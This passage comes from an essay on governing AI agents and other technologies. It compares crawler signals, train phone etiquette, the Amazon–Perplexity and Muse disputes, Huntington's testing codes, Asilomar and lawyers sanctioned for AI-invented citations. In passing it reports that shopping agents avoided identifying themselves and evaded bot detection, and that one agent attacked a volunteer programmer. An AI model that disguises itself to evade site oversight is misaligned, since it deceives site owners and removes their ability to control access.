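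Cloudflare has its own version, called Content Signals, which site owners add to robots.txt. In July 2026 it announced an extra field for what a bot may keep. "Immediate" lets the bot use the page but store nothing; "reference" lets it index the page, quote from it and link back; and "full" lets it summarise and reproduce the page. Thunderbit (2026), a company that makes scraping software, found Cloudflare's template in 4.5% of the readable robots.txt files among the 10,000 most popular sites in May 2026.

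Some owners of those sites did not deliberately choose their settings, because Cloudflare writes the file for customers who use its managed service, and it said it would add the "reference" setting to those files. An AI company could reasonably object that such a signal reflects Cloudflare's preference as much as the owner's. Still, bots that abuse Cloudflare's signals lose their verified status on its network, and the company has begun to block some AI agents by default on pages with advertisements.

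Other proposals have attracted fewer users. DeviantArt, an online art community, introduced "noai" and "noimageai" tags for individual web pages. When Liu and colleagues checked the 10,000 most popular sites in October 2024, they found "noai" on 17 and "noimageai" on 16. The company Spawning AI proposed a file called ai.txt, which software would read when it downloads a picture or other media for training. An owner could therefore change their mind about works already in a published list of training material.

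These signals face the same problem as the two messaging apps. Site owners gain nothing from a signal that no crawler reads, and crawler operators have little reason to read one that hardly any owners use. Koster got past this quickly because he could reach most people who wrote robots through one mailing list. Anyone proposing a new signal has to persuade dozens of companies, some of which would rather not know what site owners want. A signal inside robots.txt therefore has an advantage, because compliant crawlers already download the file and Zyte found a valid one for 75.8% of the landing pages of 11,100 leading sites.

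The file llms.txt serves a different purpose. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, proposed it in 2024 as a short guide to a website for language models, with a plain-text summary and links to the most useful pages. It contains no request to stay away, so a company loses nothing by reading it. Even so, PPC Land reports that although adoption rose 8.8-fold, 97% of the files received no requests from AI systems. Perhaps models can read ordinary web pages well enough without it, and an agent looking for one recipe has little use for a guide to the whole site.

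## House rules for phones on trains and agents on websites

A robots.txt file is only a request, but whoever runs a place can set conditions for entry and remove people who ignore them. Railways did this with mobile phones. Other people's calls annoyed passengers before anyone had agreed on a rule, and the railways set one. Owners of large websites are now writing similar rules for AI agents, but they have to enforce them without the help railways got from passengers.

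### Calls on Japanese trains

A passenger who dislikes a neighbour's phone call may wonder whether it is reasonable to complain. An announcement asking passengers not to make calls removes that doubt, because everyone in the carriage hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it too. This creates what Bicchieri calls a normative expectation, and a passenger who objects can cite the railway's request instead of defending a personal dislike.

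Even a small change in people's willingness to object can matter a lot. Suppose 20 passengers can hear a call and each has a 2% chance of saying something. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. If an announced rule raises each passenger's chance to 10%, the total rises to 88%. In the condition *p* × *s* > *g*, the railway has raised *p* without hiring any staff. (Real passengers are less reliable than this, because many will wait for somebody else to speak up.)

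Shimada's *Changing Manners in Japan* describes the announcements of JR East, which runs trains in the greater Tokyo area. The company asked passengers to switch their phones off near the priority seats for elderly and disabled people, and to use silent mode and not talk on the phone elsewhere on the train. The first request came from a fear that radio signals from phones might disturb heart pacemakers. That fear cannot explain the second request, because a phone also transmits when its owner sends a text. The rule for the rest of the train was about manners, and it stayed in place after officials relaxed their advice on pacemakers.

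Texting made the rule much easier to follow. *Personal Portable Pedestrian* (Ito, 2005) draws on fieldwork with Daisuke Okabe in which people kept diaries of their phone use. One of them exchanged messages with her boyfriend on a bus, on a railway platform and on the train home. Texting was acceptable on public transport, although voice calls were not. A passenger who could text gave up little by not calling, so *g* was small.

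In surveys by the Association of Japanese Private Railways, phone calls were the bad manners that annoyed passengers most until 2003, but they had dropped to third by 2011. The announcements may have led passengers to make fewer calls, but the ranking could also have changed because passengers got used to calls or found something else more annoying. Tolerance was probably part of the reason. Shimada cites other research in which people in their early 20s were not very annoyed by calls on trains, and 70% had made one themselves.

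JR Tokai, which serves the region between Tokyo and Osaka, responded to this change by rewriting its announcement to ask passengers to use silent mode and not to bother others with their phones. The new wording discouraged loud calls but allowed quiet ones. A spokesperson said many people now used phones without apparently annoying anyone. A railway can change its rule by changing an announcement, but people who follow an unwritten norm have to find out for themselves that others have stopped caring.

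Some people in Japan dislike these announcements. Masato Ishikawa, a professor at Meiji University, thought society should leave manners to each person's common sense. But common sense depends heavily on what other people are doing. Sayo Marumo, who lived in Pusan, South Korea, at first avoided phone calls on buses and trains there, but began making them because everybody else did. Passengers still gave cold looks to an old woman who talked very loudly.

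A railway can also apply a rule to only part of a train. On some Amtrak trains in the United States, one carriage is a "quiet car", where passengers may not make phone calls and should keep their voices down. A sign states the rule, in place of an announcement. The rule is also less of a burden, because anyone who needs to make a call can walk to the next carriage. Passengers in the quiet car have usually chosen it for the quiet, so they are probably more willing to remind others of the rule.

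### What Americans disapprove of and do anyway

Many places where people use phones have no railway or other owner to announce a rule. Rainie and Zickuhr (2015), in *Americans’ Views on Mobile Etiquette*, report on a Pew Research Center survey of 3,217 American adults, which Pew conducted in mid-2014. It asked where people thought it was generally acceptable to use a mobile phone:

| Place | Generally acceptable |
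|---|---|
| Walking down the street | 77% |
| Public transport | 75% |
| Waiting in line | 74% |
| Restaurant | 38% |
| Family dinner | 12% |
| Meeting | 5% |
| Cinema or other quiet place | 5% |
| Religious service | 4% |

The figure for public transport suggests that Americans were more relaxed about phones than JR East, although Pew asked about phone use in general and JR East mainly objected to talking.

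People did not always act on their disapproval. Pew found that 82% of adults thought phone use at social gatherings hurt the conversation at least occasionally. Yet 89% of phone owners had used their phone at the last gathering they attended, and 86% said someone else there had too.

Some of this gap comes from the way Pew asked the questions. A "social gathering" could be a picnic as well as a family dinner, and reading a single text message counted as using a phone. Most people also had a sociable reason for using their phones. In Pew's survey, 78% mentioned a use connected with the group, such as posting a picture of it or looking up information for it, and 30% mentioned a way of withdrawing from it.

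The rest of the gap fits Bicchieri's account of norms. Most people believed phones were bad for a gathering, but they had also just watched somebody use one. Few people who disapprove of a behaviour hold back from it unless they expect others to do the same. A guest who complains also has to criticise a friend, who may well have seen the guest checking messages shortly before.

Americans disapproved most of phone use in meetings, cinemas and religious services, which all have somebody in charge who can announce a rule. People are also expected to pay attention in these places, so the survey can't show how much having somebody in charge matters.

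### Announcing a rule to an agent's user

Website owners usually state their rules in terms of service, which few visitors read. Engadget's *Amazon and Perplexity are fighting over the future of AI shopping* quotes Amazon's terms, which prohibit "any use of data mining, robots, or similar data gathering and extraction tools". This rule clearly covers a program that copies thousands of prices, but less clearly covers an agent that buys one pair of shoes for the account holder.

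In September 2026, Amazon made its rule much harder to miss when it began blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta that can shop for its users. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that people who sent Muse to Amazon saw a popup about an "unauthorized AI agent", which said that continued access "violates Amazon’s Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed". Like an announcement on a train, the popup reached people while they were breaking the rule.

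But other customers can't help enforce it. Somebody who talks on a train may annoy 20 people, any of whom might object, whereas Amazon's other customers don't know when an agent is using the site. The website's owner has to detect agents alone, and this has become harder. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* that sites used to recognise bots by signs such as their names, their network addresses or the inhuman speed of their requests. Many agents now work inside a user's browser, already logged in to the user's accounts. They can also avoid the patterns of mouse movement and scrolling that gave earlier bots away.

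Many site owners rely on Cloudflare, which can block a bot before it reaches the site. Cloudflare's traffic statistics separate bots that collect training data from those that serve search engines and those that act on a user's request. Pattison and colleagues cite its figures for 2025, when training crawlers produced up to 32 times as much traffic as agents acting for users. An owner who blocks all bots to stop the crawlers therefore also turns away a much smaller number of agents acting for customers.

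If a website owner keeps Cloudflare's default blocking of some agents, Cloudflare's choice becomes the site's house rule. JR East and JR Tokai could try different rules and see how passengers reacted, but a Cloudflare default can apply to a great many sites at once.

### Proving who sent an agent

A site owner who wants to admit some agents and refuse others has to tell them apart. A cryptographic signature is much harder to fake than the name in a user-agent string. The company that runs the agent creates two linked keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other. Its software signs each request with the secret key, and the signature covers the site's address and an expiry time. The site checks the signature against the published key. A thief who copies a signed request can't use it on another site or after it has expired.

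This kind of signature identifies the company that runs the agent, but not the customer who sent it or what that customer has allowed it to do. For that, Pattison and colleagues suggest extending login standards such as OAuth. With OAuth, the user logs in on the site itself and approves a limited set of actions, such as viewing past orders. The site then gives the agent a token, a string of characters that works only for those actions. The agent never needs the user's password, and the site can cancel the token at any time. On sites that people can visit anonymously, Pattison and colleagues think an agent should be able to show that somebody has authorised it without revealing who.

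These methods would address two of Amazon's objections to Muse. Amazon says Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' login details. (Meta says Muse keeps anything users share in secure storage and cannot see their passwords.) But a site has to agree to issue tokens, and Amazon has asked Meta to leave its store out of Muse.

An agent that identifies itself is also easier to block. If sites block these agents while disguised ones get through, developers have a reason to disguise theirs, just as office workers have a reason to hide their use of AI. A site that wants agents to identify themselves will probably have to let some of them in.

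### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity also centred on identification. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an optional AI assistant that can shop for the user. Before Comet's release in 2025, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that the company's AI products could not use the store, and it repeated this after the launch. Identifying the assistant in its user-agent string would have allowed Amazon to block it, and Perplexity chose not to do so. On 31 October 2025, Amazon's lawyer sent Perplexity a letter demanding that it stop. Kaba (2025) wrote in *Demand to Cease and Desist* that Perplexity had "persistently refused to operate transparently".

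Amazon sued Perplexity four days later under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law. PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* reports that Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction on 9 March 2026, one business day after the hearing. A preliminary injunction applies only until the court decides the case. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended this one while Perplexity appealed.

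On 4 August, a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel threw out the injunction. The main question was who "accesses" Amazon's computers when the assistant shops. The assistant takes screenshots of the page in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. Smith (2026) wrote for the panel in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* that the user accesses Amazon, using the assistant as a tool. Smith also warned that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users criminally liable for helping Perplexity.

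Amazon had argued that Perplexity should be responsible for what the assistant does, because the assistant acts autonomously and takes its directions from Perplexity's servers. This argument has some merit, since a user who asks for cheap batteries doesn't decide which buttons to click. Smith accepted that the answer might differ if Perplexity exercised more control, and left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other kinds of law.

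In a footnote, Smith added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Amazon first tried to revive the injunction by asking the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On 10 September, the court rejected Amazon's latest request and left the August ruling in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. Then, much as the footnote suggested, Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that, in Constantin's account, relies on contract law instead of hacking law. The complaint also accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

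Amazon's house rule therefore still applies, but if the user is the one accessing the store, then it is the user who breaks the rule. A website can punish users by closing their accounts, and Pattison and colleagues note that X's head of product has threatened to ban people who experiment with similar automated access. A ban is a heavy penalty for someone who relies on their account, but a shop that bans people for using software to buy things also loses their sales.

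### Three principles and the case for the sites

Shortly before the Ninth Circuit's ruling, Pattison and colleagues argued that websites have too much freedom to refuse agents. They proposed principles of delegation, transparency and proportional restriction.

Under delegation, anyone entitled to use a site should ordinarily be able to use it through an agent they have authorised. Pattison and colleagues compare the agent to a relative who makes medical decisions for a patient, since ignoring the relative means ignoring the patient's authority. They consider the objection that sites may forbid people to share an account with a friend, and reply that the friend might otherwise have paid for the service, whereas an AI agent would never have been a customer.

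That reply works well for a newspaper subscription but less well for a shop. The shop keeps its customer when an agent does the buying, but the company that makes the agent may be a competitor. *Amazon's fight with Meta* (Bishop, 2026) presents the dispute over Muse as being about who owns the customer relationship. If shoppers tell Muse what they want, Meta learns this and can influence where they buy it. Pattison and colleagues would forbid an agent to collect training data while it runs errands for a user, but the company behind it can gain in other ways.

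Transparency requires websites to disclose which agents they admit, what they block and why, and agents to identify themselves and the people they act for. Pattison and colleagues are especially critical of sites that secretly block or slow down agents, because the user can't tell whether the agent or the site is at fault. This principle is the easiest to accept. Amazon at least told users in a popup that it was blocking Muse, and why, but Perplexity's assistant did not identify itself.

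Proportional restriction means that a site may restrict agents only to deal with a concrete risk. The restriction must suit its purpose, be the mildest measure that would work, and have drawbacks that don't outweigh its benefits. Pattison and colleagues accept server costs, fraud, safety and other people's privacy as good reasons. They reject locking in users' data, protecting a company from competition, and speculation about what might go wrong. They also doubt that protecting advertising revenue is a good reason, because people can already use ad blockers.

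Amazon's complaint that agents bypass its personalised shopping pages would probably fail this test. Its security concerns might pass, but Amazon would need better evidence than it gave the Ninth Circuit. Only one of the risks in its expert's declaration involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon.

Website owners can answer that they pay for their servers and that US competition law generally does not require a company to help its rivals. Amazon's spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which the spokesperson said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. A restaurant might refuse because customers would blame it for cold food, and it would not normally have to prove that they would.

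Agents can also be expensive for the sites they visit. Platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an agent may generate 20 times as much traffic as a person to answer one request. If 5% of a site's visitors switched to such agents and the rest behaved as before, its traffic would nearly double (0.95 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.95 times the original). The site would also earn less from advertising. Courts have sometimes protected sites from much smaller burdens. In 2000, a court stopped the auction search service Bidder's Edge from crawling eBay, although its crawler made up only about 1.5% of eBay's daily traffic.

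Pattison and colleagues would let a site restrict agents if it could show that they impose burdens like these. They also accept that Wikipedia was right to ban TomWikiAssist, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude that began editing and creating articles in March 2026. It identified itself as an AI and was fairly well behaved, but hundreds of agents like it could overwhelm the volunteers who review new articles.

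However, they want sites to treat human-only spaces as exceptional and to justify each one concretely. This seems too strict for small sites. A volunteer who runs a gardening forum should not need to gather evidence before refusing agents, any more than Amtrak should have to prove that phone calls are harmful before marking one carriage as quiet. People who dislike the rule can go to another forum, just as passengers can go to another carriage. Proportional restriction makes much more sense for a company so large that its users have no good alternative.

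### Who speaks for the users

Both sides in the shopping dispute claim to be defending users. Engadget quotes Perplexity's complaint that Amazon's demands are "a threat to all internet users". Bishop (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency when it blocked Muse.

Both also have money at stake. According to PPC Land, Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, reached more than 300 million users in 2025 and brought in nearly $12 billion in additional annualised sales. In May 2026 Amazon replaced Rufus with Alexa for Shopping, which works from the store's search bar by default (Bloomberg, *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push*, 2026). TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI as well.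 If it succeeds, many shoppers who want AI help on Amazon will have to use Amazon's assistant.

No shopper was a party to *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Civil liberties groups came closest to representing shoppers. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents* describes the brief in which the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the law. Smith also relied on a brief by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mozilla and others that explained Perplexity's assistant. Trade groups for retailers, airlines and news publishers filed briefs too. The judges considered consumer choice only when deciding whether to keep the injunction. They had no way to find out how many shoppers want agents or what limits they would accept.

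Japan's private railways repeatedly surveyed passengers about what annoyed them. Passengers often can't choose another railway, so the surveys gave them some influence they did not have as customers. Amazon could likewise ask its customers which agents they want to use and publish the answers.

Pattison and colleagues have more faith in competition. If websites had to disclose which agents they block, users could switch to sites that allow them. This might work for shoe shops, since a customer can easily find another. It would put less pressure on Amazon, because a customer who leaves gives up its selection, delivery service and saved order history.

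## Professional codes in genetic testing

A profession's rules apply to its members wherever they work, whereas Amazon can shut an AI agent out of its own store but can't control what the agent does on other sites. This wider reach helped doctors govern genetic testing before most legislatures had considered it. Nearly everyone who ordered a test for Huntington's disease, ran it in a laboratory or explained the result belonged to one of a few medical and scientific professions, which had trained them and could discipline them.

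In the condition *p* × *s* > *g*, the penalty *s* is unusually large for a doctor, because a medical licence takes many years to earn and the board that issued it can suspend or revoke it. The gain, *g*, is usually small, since a clinician in a public hospital earns nothing extra by skipping a counselling session. The chance of detection, *p*, is also fairly high, because the laboratory receives a form with the doctor's name on it.

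The bodies that write guidelines are seldom the ones that discipline doctors. A society of geneticists, for example, can't revoke a licence. Its guidelines matter mostly because colleagues follow them, and because licensing boards and courts may treat them as evidence of what a competent doctor would have done.

### Huntington's disease

Huntington's disease usually appears in middle age, and each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting it. When laboratories began to offer predictive tests in 1986, doctors could do nothing to prevent or cure it. The International Huntington Association, which represents affected families, and a research group of the World Federation of Neurology had decided a year earlier to write guidelines together. They adopted a first version in 1989 and revised it after scientists found the gene in 1993. Under the revised version, *Guidelines for the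 molecular genetics predictive test in Huntington's disease* (1994), a test goes as follows:

1. An adult asks for the test freely. Clinics refuse requests from relatives, employers and insurers, and do not test children.
2. A counsellor explains the disease, the test, and what each result could mean for the person's family, job and insurance.
3. The person normally waits at least a month before deciding.
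4. The laboratory keeps the result from the counsellors until shortly before the appointment, so that it can't colour their advice.
5. A counsellor gives the result in person, never by telephone or post. Until the appointment, the person can still choose not to hear it.
6. The counsellor gets in touch within a week, whatever the result.

Nobody can go back to not knowing a result, so most of the protection comes beforehand.

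The hardest cases involve a relative who does not want to know. Suppose a woman's grandfather had Huntington's and her father has never taken the test. Her father has a 50% chance of carrying the gene, and she has a 25% chance. If she tests positive, he almost certainly carries it too. Even a negative result changes his odds. A carrier passes on the normal copy half the time and a non-carrier always does, so her father's chance falls to

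(½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × 1) = 1/3.

The committee told counsellors to seek an agreement between parent and child. A considerable majority of the families' representatives thought that, if this failed, an adult child's right to know should come first. The father has no part in the arrangement between his daughter and the clinic, but people in his position had at least helped to write the rule. *Recommendations for the predictive genetic test in Huntington's disease* (MacLeod, Tibben and colleagues, 2012) kept the advice to seek a solution but dropped the sentence about whose right comes first.

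The rule on age is the easiest to check. *Predictive testing of minors for Huntington's disease* (Quarrell, Clarke and colleagues, 2017) found that British centres reported 60 predictive tests on people under 18 between 1994 and 2015, or 0.63% of all predictive tests. Dutch doctors ordered 23 between 1997 and 2016. In both countries about four-fifths of these young people were 16 or 17, and the most common reason for testing them early was that they were nearly 18. Others were pregnant, or were in local authority care and likely to have less support as adults. British centres report voluntarily, so the true number may be higher. The figures also do not show whether clinics kept to the month's wait.

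In one Dutch case, a child neurologist ordered the Huntington's test after a minor persistently asked for it. The laboratory in Leiden, which analyses all of the country's Huntington's samples, noticed only after it had finished the analysis. It now accepts predictive orders only from clinical geneticists and checks the reason for every request about a minor. The laboratory can therefore enforce the rule on every doctor in the Netherlands, including those who haven't read the guidelines.

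American clinics have no such bottleneck. The Huntington's Disease Society of America (HDSA) describes its protocol as recommended procedures and adds that "they are not regulations". It keeps a list of centres whose procedures appear to meet the protocol. *Cost of Predictive Genetic Testing for Huntington's Disease at Centers of Excellence* (Massey, Orem and Sung, 2021) found that these specialist centres all reported following the same protocol, although their costs varied widely. This is weaker evidence than the British and Dutch counts because the centres were describing their own practice.

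Most people at risk of Huntington's disease never take the predictive test. Baig, Strong and colleagues (2016), in *22 years of predictive testing for Huntington's disease*, counted 9,407 predictive tests at 23 British centres between 1993 and 2014, and estimated that 17.4% of the adults at 50% risk had taken one. Many earlier estimates were too high because researchers divided the number of tests by the number of people at risk on a single date, which left out the people who join that group every year.

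Low uptake is consistent with a code that leaves people free to refuse, but it may also have less welcome causes. Baig and colleagues mention the lack of a treatment and the fear of bad news, but also travel, missed work and an inflexible testing process. Some people may stay away because of the steps meant to protect them. *Ethics in genetic counselling* describes patients who arrive determined to have the test at once. Most agree to counselling when staff explain the reasons for it, but the article acknowledges that the evidence does not fully justify the guidelines.

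### Findings nobody asked for

A Huntington's clinic can spend weeks on one disease because the patient has asked about only one. Sequencing made this harder, because a laboratory that reads all of a patient's protein-coding genes to explain a seizure can also look for variants that cause cancer or heart disease. In March 2013, the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) recommended that laboratories always check 56 genes (early documents count 57) linked to serious conditions that doctors can often prevent or treat. Laboratories were to report harmful variants in these genes to the doctor who had ordered the test, whatever the patient wanted. A patient who objected could only refuse sequencing altogether.

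The College's working group argued that doctors have a duty to warn patients of serious danger, and that this duty outweighs a patient's wish not to know, as it does with unexpected findings elsewhere in medicine. It also thought proper counselling on so many diseases would be impractical. The comparison with other unexpected findings is imperfect because a radiologist examining a broken rib may see a tumour by chance, whereas the College wanted laboratories to search for these variants deliberately. Critics objected that patients had an established right to refuse such information, and the working group admitted it had too little evidence on benefits, risks and costs.

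Laboratories began to depart from the rule within two months. GenomeWeb (2013) reported that two testing companies, GeneDx and Ambry, would look for the listed variants but let patients decline. The College kept the rule at first, and ACMG's *Incidental Findings in Clinical Genomics* repeated that patients could not opt out of this part of the report.

Early in 2014, the College surveyed its members, and most respondents thought laboratories should consider patients' preferences and let them opt out (ACMG, 2014). The board changed the recommendation on 27 March. *Recent Activities of the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics* (ACMG, 2014) records that patients would now choose whether to opt out when their sample was sent to the laboratory, after a doctor had explained what the choice meant. *In Reversal, Genetics Group Says Patients Should Be Allowed to Refuse* (Couzin-Frankel,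 2014) attributed the change to apparent pressure from members.

In Bicchieri's terms, the College had published a rule without the normative expectation to support it. Most members did not think they ought to override a patient's refusal, and they could see well-known laboratories offering patients a choice. But the profession corrected its mistake in about a year.

The College has since expanded the list. *ACMG SF v3.3 list for reporting of secondary findings* (Lee, Abul-Husn and colleagues, 2025) added three genes, bringing the total to 84, and described adherence as "completely voluntary". The list has less influence abroad. *Reporting practices for secondary findings among ERN GENTURIS member institutions* notes that not all European countries have adopted it, and that the European Society of Human Genetics opposes routine searches for such findings.

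### Children and the diseases of adulthood

The 2013 list also conflicted with an older rule about children. British geneticists published guidance in 1994, and two American societies, one of them the College, followed in 1995. The main message, summarised in *Predictive Genetic Testing of Children for Adult-Onset Conditions*, has barely changed since. Doctors should wait until the child is old enough to decide, unless the test has a medical benefit now. An early test takes that decision away from the child, and parents may treat a child differently if they know the child will fall ill in 30 years.

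The Huntington's committee applied this reasoning to pregnancy. It saw no valid reason to test a fetus if the couple intended to continue the pregnancy whatever the result, because the child would be born with a test result it had never asked for.

But the College's list included *BRCA1* and *BRCA2*, in which harmful variants greatly increase the risk of breast and ovarian cancer in adulthood, and laboratories were to report these variants in children too. The best argument for doing so is that a child with a harmful *BRCA1* variant has usually inherited it from a parent, who can have extra screening or preventive surgery now. The child benefits if the parent survives. This argument is serious for *BRCA1* but much weaker for Huntington's, because early knowledge gave the parent no way to prevent the disease. A single rule for all adult-onset diseases therefore misses a difference that matters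 a great deal to families.

Guidelines now allow some exceptions. *Pediatric predictive testing to inform preimplantation genetic testing* lists severe family distress and specific decisions about the future among the accepted reasons, and notes that some of the wording is subjective. *Genetic testing of children for adult-onset conditions* cites evidence from clinicians in Britain, the United States and Australia that parents still regularly ask for tests, sometimes years before any treatment could begin.

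There is little evidence on whether early testing harms children. MacLeod and colleagues set the minimum age for Huntington's tests at 18 as a precaution. They called the figure arbitrary but preferred it to the age of majority, which for medical decisions was as low as 14 in Portugal. When nearly every clinic follows such a rule, researchers have few cases that could show whether it is right. Quarrell and colleagues had no information on how the 83 young people in their study fared later.

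### Asilomar and the power of a grant

Molecular biologists had restrained themselves before their field had a commercial product. In 1974, leading researchers agreed to suspend some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until the dangers had been assessed. About 150 scientists then met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, they agreed, though not unanimously, that the work should resume under strict guidelines. They matched physical and biological containment to the likely hazard of each type of experiment, and recommended postponing the most dangerous ones.

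A moratorium among 150 scientists and their colleagues might have broken down as soon as one group saw a chance to publish first. But in July 1976, only 17 months after the meeting, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued its own guidelines. The NIH funded much of American biology, so a researcher who ignored the guidelines could now lose a grant as well as the respect of colleagues. The National Science Foundation could likewise set conditions for its network because it funded it.

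The NIH guidelines did not bind companies that paid for their own research, although many said they would comply. Asilomar also had a narrower membership than the Huntington's committee, where family associations represented people at risk of the disease. Lawyers and 16 journalists attended Asilomar, but nobody there represented the people who lived near the laboratories.

### Selling tests without a doctor

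From 2007, companies sold health-related genetic tests directly to the public. A customer of 23andMe, the best known of them, posted a tube of saliva and read the results online. No doctor ordered the test, so no doctor could refuse it or insist on counselling. The company held no medical licence and did not need referrals from geneticists, so their disapproval did it little harm. Professional bodies objected, particularly to companies that tested children. *Marginally scientific* reports that the American Academy of Pediatrics and the ACMG "strongly discourage" such tests, but these bodies had no way to stop a parent from buying one.

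The companies had a reasonable reply. The Huntington's procedure suits a fatal, incurable disease, but few people need a month to reflect before learning about a minor trait, such as a likely dislike of coriander. Their customers were also adults who wanted information about their own bodies. This reply is weaker for serious diseases, and 23andMe sold results for those together with results for minor traits.

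An existing law eventually did what the professional codes could not. In a *Warning Letter* dated 22 November 2013, the US Food and Drug Administration told 23andMe that its service was a medical device and that the company was selling it without approval. The agency cited the company's advertising of reports on 254 diseases and conditions. One of its worries was that a false positive *BRCA* result could lead a customer to have unnecessary surgery. Comstock's *FDA tells 23andMe to stop, get clearance* quotes the agency's complaint that, more than five years after sales began, 23andMe had not even started some of the studies it needed.

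23andMe (2013) admitted that it had not met the FDA's expectations. It soon stopped offering health reports to new customers but kept selling ancestry tests. From 2015 it brought back some health reports with the FDA's permission. Stanford Law School's *The FDA Drops an Anvil on 23andMe* (2013) called the company the only substantial one left in its industry, so a single letter from the FDA was enough to change the market after geneticists had been objecting for six years.

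The letter covered the accuracy and safety of the tests, but not what would happen to the data. In March 2025, 23andMe filed for bankruptcy with the genetic data of about 15 million customers. Its privacy policy allowed it to transfer that data to anyone who bought the business. More than two dozen states went to court to argue that the company needed each customer's consent to do so. The drug company Regeneron offered $256 million, but a non-profit led by 23andMe's co-founder, Anne Wojcicki, won with $305 million. Both bidders promised to keep the existing privacy policy, so customers may have lost little, but they had no say in who got their data.

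The 1994 Huntington's guidelines had been much stricter. A clinic that stored DNA had to declare in writing what it would use the sample for, and could use it for almost nothing else. The federal privacy rules that bind doctors and hospitals generally did not cover 23andMe. Its customers could delete their own data, but a customer's brother, who shares about half of her DNA, could not delete hers. (Insurers and the police may also take an interest in such data.)

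### Lawyers and doctors who use AI

Professional bodies can already discipline members who use AI badly, and most have done so under old rules. In July 2024, the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 applied the association's existing model rules to generative AI. Under the opinion, lawyers must understand what a tool can and can't do, protect clients' secrets from it, check its work and supervise its use. The opinion is only advice, but the state authorities that license lawyers mostly base their own rules on the association's. The Federation of State Medical Boards similarly said in April 2024 that a doctor who uses AI remains responsible for the decision and should be able to give reasons for following or rejecting the AI's advice.

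The best-known cases involve court filings. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they cited, and then stood by, six cases that ChatGPT had invented. Later that year, Colorado suspended Zachariah Crabill after he filed a motion with invented cases and blamed an intern. He had to stop practising for 90 days. In July 2025, Judge Anna Manasco of Alabama removed three lawyers from a case over invented citations and referred them to the state bar, reasoning that fines and embarrassment had not deterred others.

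Invented citations are easy to catch because the other side's lawyers look them up and have an incentive to tell the judge. Much of what an AI agent might do for a lawyer is harder to detect. If an agent searches a client's files and pastes a confidential figure into an email to the wrong person, the recipient may never mention it. The same duty applies, but the probability of detection, *p*, is much lower.

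Supervision also has to change when software acts instead of drafting. A lawyer can correct a draft before filing it, but an agent may have sent the email, accepted the settlement or paid the fee before anyone reads its work. The Huntington's guidelines offer a sensible model because they put the wait before the step that nobody can undo. A bar association could likewise require a lawyer to approve each filing, payment or binding offer, while letting the agent search and summarise freely. A month's wait would be far too long for most legal work, but even a minute's review would catch some mistakes.

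The threat of losing a licence restrains only people who still need one, and Laurence Canter, the green card lawyer, no longer needed his when Tennessee disbarred him. Companies that sell legal or medical help directly to the public may never have had a licence. The Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection agency, took action against DoNotPay because it had advertised its software as "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 in an order that became final in February 2025. As with 23andMe, a government agency stepped in where the profession had no member to discipline.

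A state can also let others do work that the law had reserved for a profession. In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which software from the company Doctronic renews some routine prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. Doctors controlled prescriptions because the law gave them that control, so Utah could temporarily give part of it to a company.

### People who build agents

Nobody needs a licence to build an AI agent. The Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists, has a code of ethics and can expel members who violate it, but an expelled programmer can keep working. The United States briefly had a national licensing exam for software engineers. The council that ran it dropped it after April 2019 because only 81 people had taken it since 2013. Few employers asked for the licence, so few engineers had a reason to get one.

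Legislatures could make such a licence compulsory, but the comparison with medicine has limits. One doctor usually orders a Huntington's test, and a board can judge that doctor's decision. But hundreds of people may work on an agent, which can make it very hard to tell whose decision led it to attack a volunteer programmer or ignore a website's request. The Huntington's procedure also stayed useful for decades because the test changed little after 1993, but a syllabus on building agents could be out of date before the first candidates sat the exam.

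Asilomar is also of little use as a model for AI. Most of the biologists there relied on public grants, which the NIH could withhold. The largest AI companies get their money from investment and sales, so no public funder can require their researchers to keep their promises as a condition of funding.

The Leiden laboratory is a more useful model because it could decline orders from the wrong kind of doctor without having to discipline anyone. A company that sells an agent for drafting lawsuits could similarly accept only licensed lawyers as customers, so that every user would be subject to discipline by a bar. This would work for specialised products if competitors did the same, but it would not cover a general assistant, which anyone can ask to draft a lawsuit.

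## Industry promises made in place of a statute

No licensing board oversees the companies that sell general assistants, but these companies can publicly promise to restrain themselves. Governments sometimes accept such a promise from a whole industry in place of a law. The companies avoid a statute that might be stricter, and the public gets some protection without waiting for a law. If the companies break their promise, the government can still legislate. Insurers made such a bargain over genetic tests, and AI companies made one with the White House in 2023.

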